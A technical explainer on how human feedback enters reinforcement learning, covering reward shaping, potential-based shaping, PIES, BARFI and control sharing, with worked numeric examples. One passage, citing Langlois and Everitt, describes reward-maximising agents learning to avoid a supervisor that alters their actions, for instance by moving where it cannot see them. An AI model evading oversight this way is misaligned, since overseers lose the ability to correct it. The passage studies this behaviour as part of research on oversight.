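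Learning from full returns removes this delay but spreads the credit widely. If the person approves of the eleventh action in an episode and γ is 0.99, the first action still receives 0.90 of the approval, and the eleventh gets less than a tenth of the total credit. Averaging over many episodes distinguishes the earlier actions that mattered from those that didn't, but any single episode makes both kinds more likely.

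Mathewson and Pilarski had the opposite problem. Their actor kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that determines how much a reward affects each one. The trace shrank to 0.3 of its size at every step. At 33 steps per second, a person who takes a fifth of a second to react is about seven steps late, and by then the action has only 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%, of its original weight. Nearly all the credit therefore went to the elbow's movements at the time of the press. The arm moved smoothly, so those actions were probably similar enough to the intended one for the method to work. The problem can be avoided by fitting h with the delay correction described earlier and adding h, instead of the raw presses, to the reward.

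Advantage normalisation can also cancel the effect of the feedback. Many policy-gradient programs subtract the mean from the advantages in a batch and divide by their standard deviation, which keeps the step size steady. Suppose a batch has ten draws, one A and nine B. With the task reward alone, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised advantages are 0.9/0.3 = 3 for A and −0.1/0.3 = −0.33 for B. Adding the feedback triples both the advantages and the standard deviation, so the normalised advantages are still 2.7/0.9 = 3 and −0.3/0.9 = −0.33, and the update doesn't change. In a larger task the cancellation is only partial, because the relation between the feedback and the task reward varies across the states in a batch.

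Normalisation has the reverse effect when every attempt earns the same task reward. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that trains language-model agents to use computers, play text games and write code. Each attempt at a task earns +1 or −1 for its outcome. A second model rates every step +1 or −1 several times, and the system adds the average rating to the outcome with a default weight of 1. For each step number, it then standardises these sums across attempts to get the advantages. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the third step is rated +1 every time in one attempt and −1 every time in the other three. The outcomes alone are all −1, so the agent can't learn from them. With the ratings added, the rewards for the third step are 0, −2, −2 and −2, and the advantages are 1.73 for the step rated +1 and −0.58 for the others.

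A weight of 0.1 would give the same advantages, since standardising removes the scale. In such a group, β no longer controls how strongly the feedback affects the update, and even a weak or unreliable judgement produces a full-sized update. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends monitoring the task reward and the added reward separately, and normalising them separately where appropriate. *RLAnything* does avoid spreading credit over earlier actions, because each judgement counts only towards the step it describes.

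### What shaping has in its favour

Najar and Chetouani call reward shaping the standard approach and list uses of it from 1992 onwards. It remains popular for good reasons, even though it did worst of the four methods in Knox and Stone's 2012 comparison.

Reward shaping works with an existing learner and keeps training on-policy, so the update needs no importance weights. An on-policy learner also discards each batch after use, so it doesn't reuse old rewards after the designer retrains the feedback model h. A replay buffer, which stores past experience for repeated sampling, may still hold rewards computed from the old version. Even with on-policy training, the critic has to adjust whenever h changes.

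Feedback can also arrive after the action, because shaping needs it only before the policy update. A person can watch a recorded episode at half speed, pause and change their mind. The method also works with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's elbow by any angle within a range, because adding a number to the reward is as easy there as in a game with four buttons.

The agent stores what it learns in the policy's own parameters. After five expected updates in the example, it picks A more than half the time, even with no trainer present and no feedback model running. It has also learned from the states its own choices led to, which are the states it will meet after the trainer leaves. Because feedback affects the policy indirectly, the agent has some protection against accidental signals: a single wrong signal is diluted as much as a right one. This doesn't help if the trainer is wrong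 every time, because a persistent added reward can change which behaviour is best.

### FRESH: a feedback network as a bonus

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) tested shaping on Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games that deep reinforcement learning had played badly. Both games delay their rewards. Skiing, for instance, shows how many gates the player passed only at the end. A person watched recorded play and marked actions and states as good or bad, but could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. The first recordings were of random play, and the person gave 500 signals on them for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. The person then gave more feedback every 30 episodes. About one signal was "good" for every five that were "bad", the reverse of the positive bias in the virtual kitchen, probably because so much of the early play was random.

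A neural network learned from these labels which action was best in each state and whether the state was good. It was an ensemble with ten output branches, or heads, for actions and ten for states. The agent earned a bonus of 0.2 when it took the action the network predicted to be best, and 0.1 when it reached a state the network predicted to be good. It received either bonus only if the heads agreed closely enough. The size of each bonus stayed fixed throughout training.

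The agreement test for actions takes the standard deviation of the heads' preferred action numbers, although the numbering is arbitrary. If five heads choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the standard deviation is 0.53, which is below the limit of 1.0, so the prediction passes. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, it is 1.58 and the prediction fails, even though the two splits are equally uncertain. In Bowling, the test rejected only about 3% of the action predictions.

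Averaged over five runs, the agent scored 187 in Bowling, 21% more than a human expert. Double DQN, the same kind of learner without feedback, scored 70.5. In Skiing the agent scored −4400, level with the expert. In other tests on Bowling, feedback on actions alone did almost as well as feedback on both actions and states, but feedback on states alone was not enough. A network with a single head did worse than the human expert, and its scores varied more. Xiao and colleagues also had to subtract a penalty when the screen barely changed, because early in training the agent could get stuck collecting bonuses.

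These scores show that a few thousand labels can make up for a poor task reward, but they are weaker evidence for adding the labels to the reward. Deep TAMER scored about 180 in Bowling without using the task reward, so most of the gain may come from the feedback model. The Skiing result is better evidence, because the shaped agent outscored a policy that took the network's preferred action. Xiao and colleagues did not test using the same network to occasionally suggest actions. Their learner was also value-based, so its update contains no p(1 − p) factor.

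### Setting the weight on a robot arm

Two studies from 2025 added human feedback to the reward of a soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience and improves its policy by following the critic's estimates. Feedback therefore affects the actor only through the critic. The task was to move an object past obstacles with a simulated robot arm. The feedback came from error-related potentials, brain signals that appear when a person notices a mistake. A decoder turned each recording into a probability that the observer had seen an error. The trainer was simulated, but with realistic noise, because the program replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment.

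*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) compared this reward with a sparse reward and a dense reward over 150,000 steps. The sparse reward counted only success and collisions, and the dense reward added hand-designed guidance towards a good path.

| Stage of training | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus feedback | Dense reward |
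|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Middle third | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Although feedback was available from the first step, the success rate in the first third was only 2%. The dense reward took effect almost as slowly, which would be expected if the delay comes from delivering feedback through the reward rather than from noise in the brain signals.

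In this version the feedback was one minus the probability of an error, so it was never negative, and the arm could receive it on every step even if it achieved nothing. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed it to 0.5 minus that probability, which adds nothing when the decoder's estimate is 0.5. They trained for 250,000 steps with several feedback weights.

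| Weight on the feedback | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Mean collisions | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.74 | 2.41 | 3.40 | 1.86 |

Success was highest at a feedback weight of 0.3 and lowest at 0.5, where it fell below the unassisted agent's. The standard deviations of the success rates were between 0.32 and 0.45, too large to separate 0.1 from 0.3 with any confidence. The arm also collided least at 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm too cautious.

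Even with a weight of 0.5, feedback can outweigh the task reward, because the arm receives feedback on every step and the task reward for success only rarely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.1 per step can contribute as much as 10 to the return. A designer should therefore compare β times the feedback over a whole episode with the task reward for the same episode, rather than comparing them step by step.

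## Keeping added reward from changing the goal

An agent walks towards a goal that pays a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. A person watches and gives +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent one step from the goal can finish now and earn 10 + 1 = 11. It can also pace back and forth without ever finishing. Pacing earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

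0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy for the shaped reward therefore never reaches the goal, even though the person approved only of correct steps.

A smaller weight can prevent this. In this example, finishing is worth more than pacing once β is below about 0.2, but the limit depends on the goal reward, the discount factor and the loop that earns the most reward in the environment, which a designer rarely knows. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 also helps by reducing the value of pacing to 9.7, but it reduces the value of a goal 100 steps away from 3.7 to 0.06. The person could also give −1 for each step away from the goal, which would lower the value of pacing to −0.5. But the people who trained the virtual dogs kept rewarding the steps of a loop even when they could see the dog circling.

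Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this failure in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They added a reward that seemed reasonable, and the agent rode in a loop to collect it repeatedly (recounted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). Knox and Stone later described the same problem with human reward and called the loops "positive circuits". People tend to give more approval than disapproval, so some loop usually has a positive total reward. An agent that looks far ahead will prefer that loop to a goal that ends the reward.

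### Rewarding changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and proved that one form is always safe. The designer chooses a function of the state, called a potential and written Φ, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Any policy that is best with F is also best without it. In the walking example, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal.

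| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| From one step away to the goal | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From one step away to two | 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98 |
| From two steps away to one | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 |

The agent now earns −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.0199 for one round of pacing, and 0.0199 / (1 − 0.99²) = 1 for pacing forever. If it finishes at once, it earns the same added reward of 1, plus the goal reward of 10. The gap between the two policies is therefore 10, the same as under the task reward alone.

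The proof adds up F along an episode of T steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum collapses:

Σ γᵏ · (γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started. An agent may still earn some added reward by moving in a loop, as it does by pacing here, but it would earn the same amount under any other policy from the same start.

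When episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return unless the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. Suppose an agent can leave a room by exit X, with a task reward of 1, or exit Y, with a task reward of 0. If Φ is 0 at X and 5 at Y, the shaped return is 1 − Φ(s) for X and 4.95 − Φ(s) for Y, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. A learned potential won't be zero at terminal states unless the program sets it to zero there.

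The potential Φ must be zero at the goal, even though this can look like a mistake. If Φ is 9 just before the goal, the last step carries an added reward of −9, which takes back what the agent collected on the way. If a designer removes this penalty from all endings, an agent that crashes just short of the goal keeps its added reward for getting close. Φ must also be zero at a time limit that is part of the task. If the program merely stops recording at the limit, the critic's estimate should stand in for the rest of the episode.

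Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the earlier two-action example, approval of A and disapproval of B widen the gap between the rewards from 1 to 3, and A remains the better action.

### The potential as a baseline

For a policy-gradient agent that learns from full returns, the same sum has a less welcome consequence. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaped return from step t onward is

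G′ = G − Φ(s_t)

The potential therefore acts as a baseline and does not change the expected gradient. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this and shows that the variance of the gradient can go up or down.

The two-action example shows both effects. The agent picks A with probability 0.1. A gives a reward of 1, B gives a reward of 0, and there is no other baseline.

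| Φ(s) | Step in z after A | Step in z after B | Expected step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −0.72 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.397 |

A potential of 0.9 removes all the noise, while a potential of 3 multiplies the variance by more than five. Gupta and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic potential raises the variance. In the last row, each draw of A makes the agent less likely to pick A, and the average step is correct only because the agent draws B many times.

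If the agent already subtracts a well-trained critic, even the effect on variance disappears, because the critic learns V(s) − Φ(s) from the shaped returns and subtracting it restores the original advantage. Raw approval, by contrast, tripled the expected step in the same example because it changed the objective.

### When a potential does more

A potential can do more in an actor-critic that updates before the episode ends. The temporal-difference error becomes

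δ = r + γ(Φ(s′) + V(s′)) − (Φ(s) + V(s))

where V is the critic trained on shaped rewards. The sum Φ + V takes the place that V had without shaping. If the critic is a table that starts at zero, the agent therefore learns exactly like an unshaped agent whose critic starts at Φ. Q-learning has a similar equivalence, but with a neural network it holds only approximately, because correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

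A good starting estimate can speed up learning a lot. In the earlier example, the critic needed seven visits to get about halfway to a state's true value of 1. Setting Φ(s′) = 1 gives the action that leads to that state nearly full credit on the first visit. A wrong potential gives wrong credit just as quickly, and the agent acts on it until the critic learns to compensate. In both cases, the potential's influence on the policy fades as the critic improves.

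If the program cuts off the return after 20 steps, the term 0.99²⁰ · Φ(s_{t+20}), about 0.82 times the potential of the last state, stays in the sum. A trained critic cancels this term, but a program that counts the rest of the episode as zero leaves it in. The term is not a baseline, because the agent's actions affect which state comes last. The agent therefore learns to be in a high-potential state when the rollout ends.

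Normalising rewards by clipping them breaks the guarantee, although dividing them all by the same constant is harmless. In a loop through four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and with no discounting, the added rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −3, which sum to zero. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, they are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the agent gains 2 on each lap.

The potential may also change during training, for instance when the designer refits it to new feedback. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies stay the same if the program uses the potential current on arrival for Φ(s′) and the one current on departure for Φ(s). The term subtracted on leaving a state then cancels the term added on arriving there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against updating only one of the two terms when replaying stored experience, because they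 then no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the latest potential gives valid shaping at that moment, but the agent then learns from a series of slightly different rewards.

### Approval of an action is not a potential

A potential depends only on the state, so it can't always represent a person's preference for action A over action B. In the two-action example, both actions start in the same state and end the episode, so any potential Φ adds −Φ(s) to both and can't favour A. In longer tasks, a potential can favour an action only through the state it leads to. A designer could ask people to rate states instead, but in the FRESH experiments on Bowling, feedback on states alone was not enough.

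Wiewiora and colleagues proposed a way to include actions in 2003. Their look-ahead advice uses a potential of the state and the action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms of the sum still cancel, but they now leave −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learned value of each action is too low by its own potential, so a value-based agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses. Otherwise, approving an action makes the agent less likely to choose it. Suppose the original rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and Φ is 2 for A and 0 for B. The shaped rewards are then 1 − 2 = −1 for A and 0 for B, so the agent learns to prefer B. Adding the potential back restores the values to 1 and 0.

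Xiao (2021), in *Reward Shaping in Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that look-ahead advice biases the gradient in REINFORCE, because −Φ(s, a) depends on the action and so is not a baseline. Adding Φ(s, a) back removes the bias but also removes the advice, leaving plain REINFORCE.

With a learned critic, something survives. After the correction, the actor uses

r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

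The potential of the current action has dropped out, so approving an action doesn't directly strengthen that action. It strengthens the previous action, which led to the state where the agent took the approved one. This effect also fades as the critic's predictions improve.

Xiao also tested look-back advice, F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. The agent receives the approval at once, and it is subtracted on the next step. One task was a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, where every push reduces the reward and the agent often learns to stand still. The advice favoured pushing in the direction the car was already moving.

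| Method | Runs out of ten that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic without advice | 1 |
| State potential (closeness to the goal) | 2 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 |
| Look-back advice | 10 |

The state potential discouraged the car from backing away from the goal to gain speed. In a grid world with a puddle that the agent had to jump over, the agent learned a good policy in about 25 episodes with look-back advice and 125 without advice. Look-ahead advice helped at first, but the agent finished learning no sooner than it did without advice.

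These results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of an unchanged goal. Look-back advice needs no correction for the previous action, because the current action cannot affect it. But the current action's potential is subtracted at the next step, and that subtraction reaches the actor only through V(s′), which the critic estimates without the action that led to s′ as an input. Suppose actions A and B lead to the same next state, A has a potential of 1 and B has a potential of 0, and the agent picks A one time in ten. The critic predicts the average subtraction, 0.1, after either action, so A nets 0.9 and B nets −0.1. The difference is still 1, the same as if the designer had added the approval directly to the reward. Some of look-back advice's advantage may therefore come from changing the goal, which potentials were meant to prevent.

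### Learning a potential from arbitrary advice

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to accept any advice without changing the best policy. The designer supplies a bonus h(s, a), and the agent learns a potential whose differences reproduce it. To do this, it trains a second value function on the negative of the bonus. Once training has converged, on average

Φ(s, a) = −h(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

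and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = h(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero, because the correction to the agent's choices would then be zero as well.

Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw, which is that the correction has to use the current potential, no longer zero, instead of the initial one. The rearranged equation also shows that once the potential fits the advice, the agent receives h as added reward, so the method cannot be safe. In a test on a two-by-two grid, an adviser rewarded every move away from the goal, and the agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more.

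Adding the current potential when choosing each action fixed this, and the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Its potential kept falling as the positive advice accumulated, so the value it added when choosing an action was lower than the value it had used to shape earlier rewards, which made the recommended actions look worse.

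Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. PIES learns one value function from the task reward and another from the advice, and adds the two only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0, after which the agent is an ordinary learner. This resembles action biasing with a fading weight, except that the agent considers the advice it expects to receive later as well as the advice on the current action. PIES found the best route in the small grid whether the advice was good or bad. With good advice, it also learned faster than the unassisted agent on a 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task.

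In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5. A designer can choose these speeds only by knowing the quality of the advice beforehand. A follow-up, *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), notes that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and underuse good advice. PIES was also built on SARSA, and a policy-gradient version would need importance weights.

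### Learning how far to trust the bonus

Gupta and colleagues kept the advice in the reward but let the task reward decide how much it counts. Their method, BARFI, has two loops. In the inner loop, REINFORCE trains a policy on a blended reward:

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · task reward + φ₃(s) · added reward

The outer loop measures the resulting policy's performance on the task reward alone and adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to improve that performance. If the added reward makes the policy worse at the task, the outer loop can set φ₃ to zero or make it negative. The outer loop also lowers the inner discount factor when it can, which favours reward blends that show soon after an action whether it was good.

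The outer loop requires the derivative of the finished policy with respect to the blend. BARFI calculates it using the fact that the gradient is zero once the inner loop has converged, because storing and differentiating every inner update would take too much memory. If the blend changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to make the gradient zero again, and this condition determines the derivative. The calculation involves the inverse of a large matrix, which BARFI approximates so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

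Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding each bonus to the reward and with using a potential-based version of the bonus. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a top score of 500, the bonus rewarded actions that matched either a good policy or a bad one. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a sound strategy for gaining energy or merely going fast.

| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, partly good advice |
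|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based version | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI lost 12 points in CartPole when the advice was good and gained 467 when the advice was bad. In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal and 50 for each entry to the central square, BARFI learned to penalise entering that square, which removed the incentive to keep going back to it.

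The last row is not a fair test of potential-based shaping. The CartPole bonus depended on the action, and the program did not correct for this as look-ahead advice requires. With full returns, such a bonus is subtracted, so good advice pushes the agent away from good actions and bad advice pushes it towards them. The scores of 9 and 500 are consistent with this reversal.

BARFI avoids having to choose between a safe bonus and an effective one, but it gives up a guarantee that holds for any advice. Its protection depends on measuring task performance, so it is weakest when the task reward is so rare that no policy earns any, which is also when human feedback is most useful. The bonuses in these experiments were also fixed formulas. A trainer whose standards rise during training would change the added reward while the outer loop was still adjusting how much weight to give it.

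### Newer guarantees and their limits

Ng and colleagues' converse still allows other kinds of safe bonuses if the designer accepts extra conditions, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes several. Forbes and colleagues' generalized reward matching, from 2024, adds any bonus immediately and deducts it in full, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. The schedule of deductions cannot depend on what the agent does later. This method allows bonuses for actions, but it doesn't help a policy-gradient agent that learns from full returns, because the bonus and its deductions cancel in the return that follows the approved action, and the expected gradient is again unchanged.

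Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, ADOPS, drops the requirement that bonuses cancel. It uses the critics' estimates to adjust each bonus so that the bonus cannot make an action with below-average task value attractive. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, while agents using earlier corrections did no better than an agent without a bonus. ADOPS's protection of the goal depends on the critics, which are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs advice. Forbes and colleagues also developed the method for exploration bonuses that a program computes, not for human approval.

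All these results concern which policies are best, and reveal little about how quickly an agent finds one or what a neural network does during training. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

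## Letting the human's choice replace the agent's

An agent that picks the right action one time in ten goes on doing so, whatever reward a person adds, until its policy has moved. Control sharing can change the very next action. Knox and Stone's version works as follows, with the fifth step added for a policy-gradient agent:

1. The agent observes the state s and computes π(a | s) for every action.
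2. The program finds a*, the action with the highest h(s, a). A person can also supply a* on the spot.
3. With probability min(β, 1), the program executes a*. Otherwise it samples an action from π and executes that.
4. The environment returns the task reward, and the program adds nothing to it.
5. The program stores the executed action, its probability under π, its probability under the behaviour distribution μ, and whether a* replaced the agent's choice.

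In the two-action example with β = 0.5, the program executes A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which immediately raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.55. The policy still gives A a probability of 0.10, so the average reward would drop back to 0.1 if the person left now. Control sharing improves behaviour before the agent has learned anything. What the agent then learns depends on how the program uses the actions that the agent did not choose.

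### When to switch

Knox and Stone's switch is random and does not depend on what the agent was about to do. The program can compute μ exactly because it has β and a*.

A person at the controls takes over when they choose, usually because the agent is in trouble. Nobody knows how likely that person was to step in at that moment, or to choose that action over a similar one, so μ is unknown. But a takeover can last many steps, which helps when a task needs several correct actions in a row. With the random switch at β = 0.5, the chance of executing A ten times in a row is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, while a person who holds the controls for all ten steps can do it every time.

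A blocker inspects each action the agent proposes and replaces it only if it is unacceptable. The person running the blocker needs to recognise bad actions and have a safe substitute ready, but doesn't need to play well. Because the decision to block depends on the proposed action, the steps left alone are a biased sample of the agent's choices, and this affects which corrections will work.

### The trap in the update

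The policy-gradient update multiplies the return or advantage by ∇log π(a | s), often called the score, which in the example is 0.9 for A and −0.1 for B. The average score is zero when the agent samples from its own policy, and the coin in the earlier example raised it to 0.40. With control sharing, it becomes

0.55 × 0.9 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.45

The average for the favoured action's logit is β(1 − π(a*)), so the distortion is largest when the agent would almost never have chosen that action itself.

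Now suppose both actions give a reward of −1, so there is nothing to learn, and the update has no baseline. If the program treats the executed actions as the agent's own, the average update is −0.45, and π(A) falls from 0.10 to 0.066. The agent learns to avoid A because the person keeps choosing it and a negative reward follows each time. Mountain Car also gives a reward of −1 at every time step before the goal.

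A well-trained critic masks the problem, because once V(s) is −1, both advantages are zero and the drift stops. But if the critic's estimate is 0.5 too high, both advantages are −0.5 and the policy drifts by −0.225 per step. The same error would average out if the agent had chosen its own actions. The bias is likely to be worst early in training, when the critic is least accurate and people step in most because the agent needs the most help.

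Importance weights remove the bias. The weight π/μ is 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 for A and 0.9/0.45 = 2 for B. Control sharing made A 5.5 times as common, and A's weight of 1/5.5 cancels that increase. The weighted average score is zero again. In the original task, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected step returns to 0.09, its value without the person.

The person's help therefore doesn't speed up the expected update, but it reduces the variance of the step from 0.058 to 0.004, which may let the designer use a larger step size. The agent also earns more reward during training and, in a longer task, reaches useful states that it would rarely find alone.

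### What PPO does with these samples

In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) advises checking that stored actions match their log-probabilities. Control sharing can break this match through the wrong denominator described earlier, or if the program stores the agent's proposed action when the environment received the human's.

Correcting the stored probability is not enough for PPO. With μ in the denominator, the ratio for A starts at 0.18 instead of 1, below PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 (ε = 0.2). If A turns out badly, with an advantage of −1, PPO compares 0.18 × (−1) with 0.8 × (−1) and keeps the smaller number, −0.8. That number doesn't depend on the policy, so the sample yields no gradient. Clipping removes the incentive to lower A's probability further, as if earlier updates had already cut it by more than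 four fifths.

| Executed action | Starting ratio π/μ | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the human's choice | 0.18 | Raises π(A) | No gradient |
| B | 2 | No gradient | Lowers π(B) |

Only outcomes that support the person's choice can change the policy. If the person wrongly chooses A, A keeps failing, B keeps succeeding, and PPO learns nothing from either. Clipping also no longer keeps the policy near its previous version. After a good outcome, the incentive to raise π(A) lasts until π(A) reaches 0.66, compared with 0.12 when the agent samples its own actions.

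The designer can avoid both problems by splitting the ratio into two factors. The program multiplies each sample's objective by a fixed weight, π_old/μ, and clips only π_new/π_old, which starts at 1. Lowering β is less effective. At β = 1/6, B's ratio is just inside the clipping range, but A's is still outside it, at 0.4.

### Choosing a remedy

The next table gives the average step for the original task with a random switch, β = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1. Without the person, the average step is 0.09.

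| Treatment of the steps where a* replaced the agent's choice | Average step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat them as the agent's own | 0.45 | Drifts even when there is nothing to learn |
| Apply importance weights | 0.09 | Needs a known μ |
| Drop them | 0.045 | Wastes data, and is biased if the person reacts to the proposal |
| Store the agent's proposal instead | 0.045 | Credits the agent with the person's work |
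| Drop them from the gradient but imitate the human's action | 0.495 | Copies mistakes |

Importance weights suit the random switch but are hard to apply to a takeover, because a person cannot report the probability of each movement they might have made. They also fail if the person always chooses A in some state, since the agent then never sees B there. Weighting only the current action leaves the effect of later help in the return. If A also replaces the agent's choice on the next ten steps, the exact correction multiplies in ten more weights of 0.18, which reduces the sample's weight almost to zero.

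Dropping the replaced steps avoids having to know μ. With a random switch, the remaining actions still come from π, so their average score is zero. This doesn't hold with a blocker. If the blocker replaces every B, the only steps left are those on which the agent proposed A, and their average score is 0.9. If every step then has a reward of −1, the agent learns to avoid the only action the blocker permits. A takeover causes a similar bias if the person reacts to what the agent is starting to do. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* that policy-gradient methods typically mask the gradient on replaced steps, which makes them less suited to learning from guidance.

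Storing the proposal treats the person as part of the environment. The samples come from π, so the update is on-policy and works with any kind of switch. But B now earns 0.5 on average, because half the time the program executes A instead. With a blocker that always replaces B with A, both proposals earn 1, so the average step is zero. A penalty of −1 for each blocked proposal, given in place of the reward, fixes this by widening the gap between the actions to 2, which makes the average step 0.18. The blocker then acts like reward shaping in the update and still controls behaviour directly.

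*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses which policies different learners converge to when a supervisor alters their actions. An algorithm that maximises the observed reward finds the best policy for the world with the supervisor in it. It may therefore learn to avoid supervision that lowers its reward, for example by moving to states where the supervisor cannot see it. A policy gradient computed from proposals follows this objective. Q-learning instead converges to the policy that would be best if nobody altered the actions. The difference depends on whether the value estimate assumes that the agent or the supervisor will choose the next action. It doesn't depend on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy, since one version of SARSA, an on-policy method, converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

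An imitation loss directly raises log π(a* | s) on the replaced steps. In the example, it contributes an average step of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as the biased score. The biased update is in effect imitation whose strength and direction depend on the reward, whereas an imitation loss always points towards the human's action, and the designer sets its weight.

Imitation also works for actions the agent almost never tries, because its gradient has no factor of π(a*). Starting from a probability of 0.001, the imitation term alone brings A past one half in 16 expected updates, compared with about 340 for reward shaping with β = 1. Imitation does this even if A is the wrong action. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 steps from human takeovers and estimated that the final policy's actions were at least as valuable as the human's in the same states. The takeover actions were also further from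 optimal than ordinary demonstrations. A constant imitation loss can therefore hold back an agent that has become better than the human.

The other option is to change the learner. An off-policy actor-critic learns Q(s, a) from whatever action the program executed. To improve the actor, it samples new actions from π and uses the critic's estimates of their value. This update doesn't use the probability of the executed action, and the learner can reuse a human action many times from its replay buffer. Ma and colleagues proved that soft actor-critic, the learner used in the robot-arm studies above, still converges when another policy guides its actions, provided that the guided behaviour is at least as good as the agent's own in every state. Their supervisor was a pair of language models, one that reviewed replays and decided whether to intervene, and another that wrote a rule-based controller.

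With this supervisor, the agent earned more reward than agents with exploration bonuses on four small tasks, including a cliff-walking grid and a taxi problem. In those two, the language model wrote an optimal controller at the start. The result confirms that the agent can learn quickly from good advice, but it is a weak test of how the agent performs when the advice is bad.

### Human blockers

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a blocker on three Atari games. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent was A3C, a policy-gradient actor-critic that collects experience from several copies of the game. In Space Invaders, it was Double DQN, which is value-based. Each game had a forbidden outcome: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

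A person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours while the game ran slowly. Whenever the agent proposed a forbidden action, the person sent a safe one instead and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours. Since the blocker sat between the agent and the game, the agent still learned from its own proposals, and A3C needed no correction for μ.

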